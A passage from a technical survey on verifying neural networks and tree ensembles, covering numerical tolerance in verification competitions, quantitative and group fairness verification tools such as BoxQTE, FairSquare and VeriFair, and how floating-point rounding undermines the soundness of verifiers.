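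Rounding can also make a counterexample violate the property on one machine but not on another, as Kaulen and colleagues found in the 2025 competition. They had not seen this in earlier competitions, so they published the results under two rules. One accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property on the organisers' machine, and the other also accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁶. The table shows how the tolerance changed the results in the regular track.

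| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, 10⁻⁶ | Credited proofs, no tolerance | Credited proofs, 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |

In every row, the rise in wrong answers equals the fall in credited proofs, and no tool's count of counterexamples changed. The tolerance therefore changed these totals only by turning credited proofs into wrong answers.

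Some of those proofs may have been correct. At a radius of 0.1999999 around (0.75, 0.25), the toy network's lowest score is 0.0000002, so the approval is stable. But under a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the corner with that score counts as a violation, and a tool that correctly proves stability is marked wrong. SobolBox's "proofs" deserve less trust than the others because they come from sampling, but it is unclear from the figures how many of the 382 overturned proofs were false.

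In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) deliberately generate test cases of this kind. One of their methods computes the exact radius at which a network's decision first changes, then sets ε just below it, so that the robustness claim is true by a very small margin. Their test cases revealed several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers, as well as a programming bug.

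Ladner and colleagues changed the rules for 2026. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment, ignoring any output the tool reports. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points and any tool that reported a proof is wrong. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earns full points but does not count against other tools' proofs. In the toy example at radius 0.1999999, a tool that reports the corner as a counterexample and a tool that proves stability would both get 10 points, although only the proof is correct.

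This prevents a tolerance from overturning a correct proof, but it does not determine the truth in borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds its results, so a different software version could produce another verdict. Users who need an undisputed counterexample can search for one with a clear margin. For example, at radius 0.25 the toy network's score at (1, 0) is −0.1, which is far too low for rounding to matter.

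### Counterexamples that do not matter

A counterexample can pass every numerical check and still be irrelevant, for example because it describes an impossible person, such as someone with no race or a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Adding conditions to the specification can rule out such people, as Ranzato and colleagues did for categorical features. Conditions between numerical features, such as that years of work cannot exceed age minus 14, are just as easy to write for a solver, but someone has to think of them. Improbable people, like many of the random inputs in Calzavara and colleagues' experiments, are harder to exclude.

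The classifier may also be unsure of its answer on a counterexample. Afzal defines a "relaxed" robustness that ignores misclassifications below a chosen confidence. In one example, an image classifier recognises a horse with high confidence, but changes of up to 16/255 per pixel can make it choose another class, so a standard verifier reports a violation. All of these misclassifications have a confidence below 80 percent, so the verifier proves the relaxed property at that threshold.

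The horse would still count as a counterexample under the confidence condition of Athavale and colleagues, because the original photo gets a high-confidence answer. The condition excludes only pairs in which both inputs get low-confidence answers. In their COMPAS experiment, the verifier found a counterexample about ethnicity, but with a high enough confidence threshold it proved the property instead.

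Afzal also proposes filters that do not depend on confidence. Top-k robustness accepts a changed label if it was among the classifier's k most likely labels for the original image. For example, a network recognises a handwritten 4 with 23.56 percent confidence, and a small change to the image changes the label to 9. This is not a violation for k = 2, since 9 was the second most likely label for the original image. A stricter variant, top-k affinity, lets the user list acceptable label changes. In Afzal's example list, a 7 may become a 9 but a 4 may not.

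These filters are only appropriate if the surrounding system treats the excluded cases differently. For example, a lender can reasonably ignore low-confidence counterexamples if it sends uncertain applications to a human, but not if it acts on every label. High confidence also doesn't guarantee that a label is correct. In a well-known example that Afzal reproduces, a network correctly labels an image of a panda with 57.7 percent confidence, but after an invisible change to the image, it labels it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

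Afzal argues that the robustness property itself causes many irrelevant results. Afzal found that a significant number of counterexamples from leading verifiers were false positives, and proposes using an ensemble of classifiers to guide the search towards genuine bugs.

### What share of inputs is affected

A single counterexample does not show whether a problem affects one applicant in a million or one in two. Quantitative verification computes the share of inputs affected. *DeepGemini* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a fairness score as the percentage of the input space where changing the sensitive features cannot change the decision. The toy network with a protected attribute is fair only at credit scores of at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, so its fairness score is 20 percent.

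DeepGemini computes the score by counterexample-guided refinement:

1. Put the whole input space on a list of regions.
2. Take the oldest region and give the verifier Marabou two copies of the network that share all inputs except the sensitive ones.
3. If Marabou proves that the copies always agree in this region, add the region's size to the fairness score.
4. Otherwise, save any counterexample, cut the region in half along a non-sensitive feature and put both halves on the list.

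On the toy network, four rounds of halving produce regions of width 1/16. The regions at the two ends are fair, which gives a score of 12.5 percent. The next round raises the score to 18.75 percent, and three more raise it to 19.53 percent. The last round takes 208 calls to the verifier, 206 of which return another counterexample from the unfair middle. The method never records a region as entirely unfair, so it keeps cutting the middle into smaller pieces. Because it adds a region only after proving it fair, its score is always a lower bound.

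Xie and colleagues suggest that a bank could require a fairness score above 95 percent. A lower bound on the score can confirm that a network meets this requirement but cannot show that it fails. A bound of 60 percent might mean that the network is unfair to many people or that the verifier ran out of time.

The choice of feature to cut mattered less than one might expect. Xie and colleagues tried random choices, two methods based on the features' influence on the network, and mixtures of these. No method was always best, and they recommend starting with random cuts. On networks with 50 to 250 neurons trained on COMPAS, a mixed method reached an average lower bound of 51.48 percent in 30 minutes, compared with 26.79 percent for Libra, an earlier tool. These figures compare the tools' progress on the same networks and do not mean that half of the input space is unfair.

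FairQuant, the tool by Kim and colleagues, avoids some of this splitting because it also detects regions that are unfair throughout, such as credit scores between 0.25 and 0.5 in the toy network, and does not split them further. The total size of these regions sets an upper bound on the fairness score, and the share certified as fair is again a lower bound.

### Counting with pairs of boxes

Counting is more direct for tree ensembles because their output is constant on each box. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* introduced the tool BoxQTE in December 2025, which looks for pairs of boxes with different decisions. Suppose an ensemble approves people of one race with incomes between 300 and 600, and declines people of another race with incomes between 500 and 800, with all other features equal. Everyone in the first box with an income between 500 and 600 has a counterpart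 in the second who gets the opposite decision. If incomes may also differ by 50, the affected range widens to 450 to 600.

Comparing every pair would take too long, so BoxQTE uses the solver Z3 to find only pairs that contain a violation. After each solution, it adds a constraint excluding that pair and any others that would contribute nothing new. It then measures the union of the affected ranges to avoid counting anyone twice.

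BoxQTE can give both an upper and a lower bound at any time. Let p be the share of the input space whose boxes it has finished comparing, and a the share it has found to be affected. Then

p − a ≤ fairness score ≤ 1 − a.

If BoxQTE has processed 60 percent of the space and found 3 percent affected, the score is between 57 and 97 percent. The gap is always the unprocessed share, so BoxQTE processes large boxes first. In one run, this ordering reduced the gap after 250 seconds from 0.605 to 0.014. With a confidence threshold, the processed and affected shares refer only to inputs that BoxQTE has not yet ruled out as below it.

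The experiments used boosted ensembles of 50 trees of depth up to three, trained on five datasets. The table shows the share of the input space where changing only the sensitive feature can change the decision. The last column gives the running time when numerical features may also differ by up to 10 percent of their range.

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Affected inputs (%) | Time | Time with tolerance |
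|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | age | 0.36 | 26 s | 122 s |
| Adult | race | 0 | under 0.1 s | 90 s |
| Adult | gender | 0 | under 0.1 s | 90 s |
| Bank Marketing | age | 8.17 | 102 s | 188 s |
| COMPAS | race | 2.85 | 34 s | 75 s |
| COMPAS | gender | 1.46 | 34 s | 43 s |
| German Credit | age | 0.04 | 27 s | 87 s |
| German Credit | gender | 2.19 | 31 s | 114 s |
| Law School | race | 0.09 | 226 s | 557 s |
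| Law School | gender | 0 | under 0.1 s | 543 s |

(The table of affected shares in the paper labels the COMPAS and Law School race rows "age", but their running times match those given for race elsewhere.)

An affected share of exactly 0 proves fairness. The three proofs took almost no time, probably because those ensembles never test the feature in question. When continuous features may also differ slightly, every non-constant classifier fails the yes-or-no check, but the affected share still distinguishes a classifier that fails only in a thin strip along its decision boundary from one that fails almost everywhere.

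BoxQTE finished all 25 configurations, including five for global robustness, within the 600-second limit, taking 131 seconds on average. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* also applied the refinement method of DeepGemini and FairQuant to the same ensembles. Three versions of this method finished 5, 9 and 6 configurations, and none finished any of the 15 that allowed a tolerance. This comparison tests the general method on trees, not the original tools, which analyse neural networks. Also ignoring inputs with a confidence of 70 percent or less reduced BoxQTE's average time on the 15 configurations with a tolerance from 186 to 129 seconds.

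Knowing the affected regions also makes it easy to generate counterexamples. For age in the German Credit dataset, where one input in 2,500 is affected, BoxQTE produced 999,987 counterexamples in 32 seconds. The best of four testing tools found 1,930 in an hour, and another found 12.

The main limitation is again that the number of boxes grows exponentially. The shares also give equal weight to all parts of the input space, whether or not real people have those combinations of feature values. The 8.17 percent for Bank Marketing therefore does not mean that 8.17 percent of the bank's customers would get a different decision at another age.

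### Diagnosis, retraining and repair

A developer can use affected regions to decide where to look for the cause of a problem. In the income example, the affected region would be incomes between 500 and 600, and the developer could check how many real applicants are in that range and which trees produce the difference.

Counterexamples can also help trace unfairness to the training data. Xie and colleagues trained networks on two versions of each dataset, one free of the bias they were testing for and one with bias added. They checked whether decisions about particular groups, such as women under 25 in COMPAS, depended on race. They found counterexamples in 54 of the 60 networks trained on biased data and 17 of the 60 trained on fair data. Networks trained on fair data can still be unfair because training can give a sensitive feature some influence.

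Repairing a counterexample is harder than finding it. At radius 0.25, the toy network with b = −0.1 wrongly changes its decision at (1, 0). The score there equals b, so raising b above 0 repairs the counterexample. But b is also the lowest score in the unit square, so the repaired network approves everyone. Making an exception for the single input (1, 0) avoids this side effect, but the network still declines (0.99, 0.01). A repair therefore requires running the verifier again on the whole region and testing whether the classifier is still useful.

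Neither fairness tool has undergone these checks. Xie and colleagues leave retraining on the counterexamples to future work, and *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* leaves debugging and bias mitigation to future work. Their results show that many counterexamples are available, but not that training on them makes a model fair to people the counterexamples don't cover.

The evidence is better for image classifiers, where adversarial training uses newly found counterexamples at every step. In Afzal's experiments, DeepPoly proved 73 percent of the claims about three networks with defensive training, compared with 48 percent for eight ordinary networks. Each proof covers an entire region around an image, so the benefit extends beyond the inputs used in training. However, the two groups differ in size and structure, and one of the three defended networks was trained with DiffAI,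 which uses bounds as well as attacks. It is therefore unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the counterexamples.

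## Proving and refuting group fairness

Suppose a lender approves exactly those applicants whose income is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group A and between 0 and 0.8 in group B. The lender therefore approves 50 percent of group A but only 0.3/0.8 = 37.5 percent of group B.

If changing an applicant's group never changes a classifier's decision, no applicant is a counterexample to individual fairness. In *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning*, Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues focused on properties of this kind because, they wrote, statistical measures of fairness "can hardly be studied from a formal angle". However, several tools check statistical measures formally by proving or refuting inequalities between probabilities instead of searching for an individual counterexample.

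### Parity, odds and the four-fifths rule

Let rate_A and rate_B be the approval rates of the two groups, for example rate_A = Pr[C(x) = approve | A]. Demographic parity requires these rates to be equal. Since exact equality is rare, verifiers check a limit on the difference or on the ratio:

|rate_A − rate_B| ≤ ε
rate_B / rate_A ≥ 0.8

The second inequality is the four-fifths rule, a guideline for detecting discrimination in hiring and the main example in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018). The lender fails this test because its ratio is 0.375/0.5 = 0.75, which is below 0.8. It would pass the first test at ε = 0.15, because the difference is 0.125.

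Equalised odds compares people who have the same true outcome Y, where Y = 1 might mean that the applicant would repay:

|Pr[approve | A, Y = 1] − Pr[approve | B, Y = 1]| ≤ ε
|Pr[approve | A, Y = 0] − Pr[approve | B, Y = 0]| ≤ ε

Equal opportunity is weaker and concerns only qualified people, those with Y = 1. If exactly the applicants with incomes above 0.5 would repay, the lender makes no mistakes and satisfies equalised odds with ε = 0, though it fails the four-fifths rule.

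This conflict is general. Suppose a classifier satisfies equalised odds exactly, so that in both groups it approves a share t of the people who would repay and a share f of those who would not. If the shares who would repay are r_A and r_B, the groups' approval rates differ by (t − f)·(r_A − r_B). Exact parity requires this difference to be zero, which happens only if both groups would repay at the same rate (r_A = r_B) or the classifier approves people who would repay and people who would not at the same rate (t = f). *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines this relationship in detail.

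*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) also defines conditional statistical parity, which compares the groups only among people who match on a legitimate background factor. Among applicants with incomes between 0.4 and 0.6, the lender approves half of each group, so it satisfies this definition.

### The population model

A stability claim needs only a classifier and a set of inputs. The lender's ratio of 0.75 also depends on how incomes are distributed in each group, so the specification must include a population model, a probability distribution over people. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) writes it as a short program that generates random people. In Bastani and colleagues' version of a hiring example, the program works like this:

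- Gender: man or woman, with equal probability.
- College rank: normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 10.
- Years of experience: normal distribution with standard deviation 5 and a mean of 15 for men and 10 for women.

The classifier offers a job to anyone from a top-five college or with more than five years of experience. Under this model, it makes offers to 97.8 percent of men and 84.5 percent of women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.86, so the classifier passes.

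Developers usually fit such a model to data. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) points out that the dataset can also serve as the model, with equal probability for each row. Verification reduces to running the classifier on every row and counting, and the result holds only for the people in the dataset. For equalised odds, the model must also generate the true outcome Y. This is difficult in lending because a bank never finds out whether the applicants it declined would have repaid.

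### Enclosing the probabilities

FairSquare, which Aws Albarghouthi, Samuel Drews and colleagues published in 2017, was the first tool to certify automatically that a program meets a given fairness property, according to Drews (2020), in *Fairness, Correctness, and Automation*. It encloses each probability between two bounds:

1. Find boxes of inputs on which the classifier approves everyone in the group. Their total probability is a lower bound on the approval rate.
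2. Find boxes on which it declines everyone. One minus their total probability is an upper bound.
3. Compute the lowest and highest ratio that the bounds allow. Stop if both are on the same side of the threshold.
4. Otherwise, find more boxes and repeat.

The toy network with b = −0.1 approves 40 percent of the unit square, in a diagonal band that no finite number of boxes can fill exactly. Smaller boxes tighten the bounds on the approval rate. With a 4 by 4 grid, the network approves everyone in two cells and declines everyone in six, so the rate is between 12.5 and 62.5 percent. A 16 by 16 grid narrows this to between 34.4 and 46.9 percent.

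For the lender, suppose the bounds are 0.48 to 0.52 for group A and 0.36 to 0.39 for group B. The ratio is then between 0.36/0.52 = 0.69 and 0.39/0.48 = 0.81, which is inconclusive. If the bounds tighten to 0.49 to 0.51 and 0.37 to 0.38, the ratio is between 0.73 and 0.78. This refutes the claim but doesn't identify any individual applicant who was wronged.

The probability of a box is easy to compute. If the features are independent, it is the product of the probabilities of the box's ranges. The exact probability of a region with slanted sides is much harder to compute. *Quantifying Program Bias* notes that even computing the volume of a polytope (a region with flat sides) is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a Boolean formula.

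FairSquare finds its boxes with an SMT solver, which limits it to small classifiers. Its benchmark combines 13 classifiers with three population models, giving 39 problems. The classifiers are decision trees with up to 44 nodes, support vector machines with up to six inputs, and neural networks with one or two hidden units. When Bastani and colleagues ran FairSquare with a limit of 15 minutes per problem and a required ratio of 0.85, it settled 35 of the 39, taking between two seconds and about eight minutes on each. On the larger feed-forward networks in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021), it gave no verdict within the time limit.

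Boetius and colleagues keep the boxes but replace the SMT solver with CROWN's linear bounds and repeated halving of the inputs. Their tool, PV, works first on the undecided boxes with the highest probability. On the neural networks from the FairSquare benchmark, PV solved four more problems than FairSquare within 15 minutes. On the problems both tools solved, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare. PV is the newest method *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes for this task.

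To find PV's limits, Boetius and colleagues built a benchmark from US census data, in which a network with ten neurons predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. All the features are discrete, so a program could try every combination, but the number of combinations grows from 38,000 with four features to 2.4 billion with eight. PV verified parity between the sexes in under 30 minutes for up to seven features and exceeded the one-hour limit for eight. On the four-feature version, even a layer of 10,000 neurons hardly slowed PV down. However, the larger networks were no more accurate, so their decision boundaries may not have been more complicated.

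A refutation of group fairness gives developers no bad input to retrain on. One repair for the lender is to lower the income threshold from 0.5 to 0.44, which raises the ratio to just above 0.8 by approving another 6 percent of group A and 7.5 percent of group B. Drews describes a tool, DIGITS, that searches for such repairs automatically. It builds candidate programs from random samples of the population, then verifies that the result is fair and differs as little as possible from the original.

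### Probabilities inside a Boolean formula

Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2020), in *Justicia*, use stochastic satisfiability, which asks how likely a formula is to be true when some of its variables are random. Their example is a decision tree for health insurance. If an applicant's fitness is at least 0.61, the tree requires an income of at least 0.29. Otherwise it requires at least 0.69. With F for the fitness test and I and J for the two income tests, the tree approves when

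(not F or I) and (F or J).

If the three tests are independent, the approval rate is Pr[F]·Pr[I] + (1 − Pr[F])·Pr[J]. Ghosh and colleagues first use the same probabilities for everyone, which gives 0.41·0.93 + 0.59·0.09 = 0.43 for both age groups and a perfect ratio of 1. But older people in their model are less fit and earn more. With separate probabilities for each group, the rates are

aged 40 or over: 0.01·0.99 + 0.99·0.18 = 0.19
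under 40: 0.82·0.88 + 0.18·0.01 = 0.72

and the ratio drops to about 0.26. The tree never tests age, and the two analyses differ only in the population model. The second is still a simplification because it treats fitness and income as independent within each age group.

Justicia can also handle groups defined by several attributes, such as race and sex. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, so checking each one separately is slow. Instead, the solver can find the most favoured group by choosing the attributes that maximise the probability of approval, and the least favoured group by choosing those that maximise the probability of refusal. However, the algorithm Ghosh and colleagues list for this uses one set of feature probabilities for all groups, so on the insurance tree it would return 0.43 for both age groups and miss the disparity.

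Justicia accepts decision trees, linear classifiers and other models that it can translate into Boolean formulas, but it must first turn continuous features into yes-or-no tests. Ghosh and colleagues report that Justicia was faster and more accurate than FairSquare and the sampling-based tool VeriFair.

### One calculation for several properties

Weighted model integration works with continuous features directly. It divides the input space into regions where both the classifier and the probability density have a simple form, integrates the density over each region that meets a given condition, and adds up the results. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, express many properties as the probability that a condition O holds given a condition I:

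Pr[O | I] = weight(I and O) / weight(I).

| Property | Condition I | Condition O |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate of a group | x belongs to the group | C(x) = approve |
| Robustness to noise | x′ = x plus random noise | C(x) = C(x′) |
| Monotonicity in a feature | x is below x′ in that feature | f(x) < f(x′) |

The parity ratio is one approval rate divided by another. The second and third properties use two copies of the model, as in the 2-safety formulas. For example, suppose applicants overstate their incomes by a random amount spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The noise changes the lender's decision only for applicants whose true income is between 0.4 and 0.5, and on average for half of them. Decisions therefore change for 5 percent of group A and 6.25 percent of group B. A yes-or-no check of global robustness would fail without giving these percentages.

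Morettin and colleagues used this method to monitor a small network during training. The network had two hidden layers of eight units and used working hours, experience and hourly wage to predict whether someone earned more than $35,000 a year. They trained it on two versions of artificial data, one of which gave women lower hourly wages, and it reached about 90 percent accuracy on both. On the biased data, its parity ratio fell sharply as its accuracy rose, although gender was not an input. On the unbiased data, it violated monotonicity in one of its three features about 20 percent of the time, which measuring only accuracy and parity would have missed.

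The results are exact, but the method is slow. Morettin and colleagues give no times for the parity calculations, but in their robustness tests on a network with three inputs and three layers of 32 units, the hardest set of queries averaged 46 minutes per query, even with their best search order.

### VeriFair: a verdict with an error probability

VeriFair, a tool by Bastani and colleagues, samples people from the population model, runs the classifier on them and estimates the approval rates. It stops when the probability of a wrong verdict is at most Δ, a bound the user chooses. Bastani and colleagues mostly use Δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

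Hoeffding's inequality can be used to estimate how many samples this takes. The probability that a rate estimated from n samples is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). To refute the four-fifths rule for the lender, both estimates must be within about 0.0139 of the true rates, since (0.375 + 0.0139)/(0.5 − 0.0139) is about 0.8. This requires about 63,000 samples per group at Δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and 33,000 at Δ = 10⁻⁵, so a much smaller error probability only about doubles the number. A ratio close to the threshold requires far more samples. If the highest income in group B were 0.83, the ratio would be 0.795, and the test would need almost seven million samples per group at Δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

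Hoeffding's inequality applies to a sample size fixed in advance, but the number of samples needed depends on how close the ratio is to the threshold, which is unknown beforehand. A verifier that checked after every sample and stopped at the first favourable result would have a real error probability above Δ. VeriFair therefore uses a stricter inequality that holds for all sample sizes simultaneously, so it can stop at any time.

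VeriFair solved all 39 problems in the FairSquare benchmark in less than 200 seconds each and was faster than FairSquare on 30 of them. Its running time depends mainly on how long it takes to generate and classify a person. Translating one decision tree problem from Python to C++ cut the time from 120 seconds to 0.4. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* reports a faster method that took less than a second on each feed-forward network, while VeriFair took 62 times as long on average.

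Because VeriFair does not analyse the classifier's structure, it also works on large models. Bastani and colleagues applied it to a network that recognises sketches of dogs. Together with the networks that generate the sketches, it has about 16 million parameters. They tested whether the network recognises dogs drawn outside the United States at least 85 percent as often as dogs drawn inside it. VeriFair found that it does not, with Δ = 10⁻¹⁰, after 28,000 samples and about ten minutes. The actual ratio is about 0.59. When they set the required ratio to 0.60, VeriFair needed 84 hours, and at 0.59 it gave no result within 96 hours. FairSquare and PV may also run forever if the ratio is exactly at the threshold, because their bounds then never exclude the threshold.

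### The same classifier in another population

The error probability Δ accounts only for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. Neither Δ nor an exact proof by FairSquare or PV establishes that the population model is right. Bastani and colleagues' results for the same 13 classifiers under three population models show how much this matters. In the first model, all features are independent. The other two are Bayesian networks, which describe how features depend on each other.

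| Type of classifier | Number | Fair, independent features | Fair, Bayesian network 1 | Fair, Bayesian network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Support vector machines | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Neural networks | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All 13 classifiers pass in the first column, where the features are independent, but seven fail under both Bayesian networks. Independence means no other feature can be a proxy for gender, so a classifier that does not use gender must approve men and women at the same rate.

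Smaller changes to the population model can matter too. In the hiring example, the classifier passes the four-fifths rule if women have ten years of experience on average but fails if the average is below about 8.8. In the sketch experiment, the population consists of drawings by two generative networks, one trained on dogs from the United States and the other on dogs from elsewhere. If the second network draws less recognisable dogs than people do, part of the measured gap comes from the population model rather than the classifier.

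A population model has one advantage over a similarity relation because it can be checked against data. A lender and a regulator who disagree about incomes in group B can look them up. Ghosh and colleagues also prove how many samples are enough to ensure, with high probability, that the estimated ratio exceeds the true one by no more than a chosen factor. This limits the error from a small dataset, but not the error from an unrepresentative one or from a population that changes after the proof.

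Accurate data do not determine which differences between groups are acceptable. Bastani and colleagues also tested path-specific causal fairness, which allows gender to affect the decision through chosen intermediate features, in this case years of education. The largest decision tree and the largest support vector machine met this criterion under the second Bayesian network, where both had failed demographic parity.

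### Proofs for many populations

A verdict is more useful if it holds for a whole family of populations, but the family must be restricted. If any distribution is allowed, group A might consist entirely of people the lender approves and group B entirely of people it declines. A classifier that ignores group membership could then pass only by giving everyone the same decision.

A proof can leave a parameter of the population open. If incomes in group B are spread evenly between 0 and m, and m is at least 0.5, the lender's ratio is 2 − 1/m. This ratio is at least 0.8 whenever m is at least 5/6, so a single proof covers every m from 5/6 to 1. The value used earlier, m = 0.8, is just below this range.

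Another option is to limit how wrong the model can be. Suppose that no set of people in either group is more than τ more or less probable in reality than in the model. Each approval rate is then off by at most τ, so the true ratio is at least

(rate_B − τ) / (rate_A + τ).

With an income threshold of 0.4, the lender approves 60 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B. The ratio of these rates, 0.83, passes, but the guarantee holds for the whole family only if τ is at most 0.011. If the model misplaces 2 percent of each group, the proof no longer rules out a violation. FairSquare's and PV's bounds on the rates can be substituted directly into this formula, so extending their proofs takes almost no extra computation.

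PV also allows each probability in a query to use a different distribution, so one query could require the ratio to hold under each of several population models. Boetius and colleagues did not test this. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) mentions Shifty, a training method that gives high-confidence fairness guarantees when the make-up of the population changes (demographic shift).

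Bastani and colleagues suggest running VeriFair on real applicants as they arrive, instead of using a population model. The samples then come from the population the classifier serves, but an unfair classifier may make thousands of decisions before there is enough evidence to reject it.

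## How far a verdict of "proved" can be trusted

A verifier's verdict of "proved" can be wrong for three independent reasons. The verifier is itself a program and may contain bugs. It usually calculates with rounded numbers, so its bounds may be slightly off. Finally, its proof is about a formula over exact real numbers, but the deployed classifier also rounds, so the proof may not hold for it.

### Bugs in the verifier

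Ladner and colleagues listed at least one incorrect result for eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition. Not all of these results are false proofs, because the list also includes missing counterexamples. Apart from Agate, with its invalid counterexamples, NeuralSAT had the most incorrect results, with 94, followed by nnenum with 58, SuperSimple with 14, ACT with 10, SobolBox with two, and CORA and α,β-CROWN with one each. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v had none.

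The list may also miss some false proofs. Nobody knows the true answer to most of the competition's claims, so the organisers discover a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, every tool that "proved" the claim gets full points. Some tools also share code, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that a claim is true. SuperSimple, for instance, takes its bounds from auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN is built on.

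Benchmarks with known answers, such as SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, make it easier to catch a faulty verifier. ACT has a built-in check that runs the network on sample inputs and compares the values with the bounds ACT has computed for them. A value outside its bounds reveals a bug. But a verifier that passes these tests may still fail on another network.

### Rounding inside the verifier

When b = −0.1, the toy network's exact score at the corner (0.95, 0.05) is 0, but rounding turns it into a tiny positive number, as shown earlier. A verifier that used this number as its lower bound would wrongly report the approval at (0.75, 0.25) as stable at radius 0.2.

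The standard remedy is to round outwards. After each operation, the verifier rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the exact value always stays between them. At the corner, it would then get a range that includes 0 and could not report a proof. Zonotope methods widen their bounds in a similar way, and sound implementations of DeepPoly and CROWN evaluate their linear functions with interval arithmetic. The bounds get slightly looser, but rounding can no longer cause a false proof about the exact network.

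Verifiers that rely on an optimisation solver are harder to protect, because such solvers may use shortcuts that are not strictly sound. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that exploited numerical errors of this kind. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity later tested several verifiers on that network in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use optimisation, gave wrong verdicts, but the tools that relied on bound propagation did not.

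### The formula and the program

Suppose a verifier has no bugs and calculates with exact fractions. It can still be wrong about the deployed classifier, as the following sum shows:

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

Most neural networks run in single precision, which stores 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, it can represent only every second whole number, so 16,777,217 is rounded to 16,777,216. Subtracting 2²⁴ then gives 0 instead of the exact answer, 1. Double precision stores 53 digits and gives 1.

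The order of operations matters too. A program that computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gets 1 even in single precision. Order also affects sums of ordinary numbers, though the differences are smaller. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A classifier that approves applicants whose total is above 0.6 could therefore approve or decline the same applicant depending on the order of addition.

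An ONNX file does not specify the order of these additions. Cordeiro and colleagues list several things that can change it. Parallel processors split up a sum and combine the parts in varying order. Software for running networks may use different algorithms for the same layer, or merge two layers to save time. Functions such as the exponential also differ slightly between mathematical libraries. The same network can therefore give slightly different scores on two computers, or even in two runs on one computer.

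Szász and colleagues use this to distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact output of the network. It is practically sound if they contain every output that the program can produce in the environment where it runs. Let R(x′, E) be the set of scores that the program can return for the input x′ in environment E, which includes the hardware, the number format and the possible orders of operations. A practically sound proof of a positive score must show that

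for all x′ in P(x) that the program can represent, and all s in R(x′, E): s > 0.

Outward rounding makes a verifier theoretically sound but not necessarily practically sound. Suppose a verifier computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in single precision and rounds outwards. If it adds 2²⁴ and 1 first, it gets a range from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2. Subtracting 2²⁴ then gives a range from 0 to 2, which contains the results of both orders of operations. If it subtracts first, it gets exactly 1, with no rounding. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but a program that adds first returns 0, which is outside the verifier's range.

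Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it uses the same order of operations and precision as the program. If the program may add numbers in any order, then for some sums, bounds computed in a badly chosen order miss a possible result. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always find the lowest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard. DeepPoly, CROWN and zonotope methods have the same weakness because they treat a plain sum of constants much as interval arithmetic does. In experiments, Szász and colleagues showed that a deployed network's behaviour can differ from that of the verified model, and none of the eight verifiers they tested was practically sound.

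### How often rounding matters

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding affects networks that nobody has manipulated. The experiments used a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified and that calculates with exact fractions. The certifier therefore has no rounding errors, and no bugs in anything the formal proof covers. The only remaining source of error is the difference between the network's mathematical formula and the program that runs it.

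The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the score can change. It certifies an input for a radius ε in ℓ2 (straight-line) distance if the score is greater than L·ε. To find L, it takes the most that each layer can stretch a distance and multiplies these factors together. For the toy network the factors are 2 and √5, so L is about 4.47. At (0.75, 0.25), where the score is 0.4, the method certifies radii below 0.089, but the decision is actually stable for radii below 0.283. This gap might be expected to keep small rounding errors from mattering.

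A classifier can be certified as robust around an input and still classify another input within the certified radius differently. Murray found 30 such certified inputs for each of three image classifiers. But the radii were tiny, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, while the standard radii for these models are 0.141 to 0.3. At the standard radii, Murray searched for a counterexample near every certified test image and found none.

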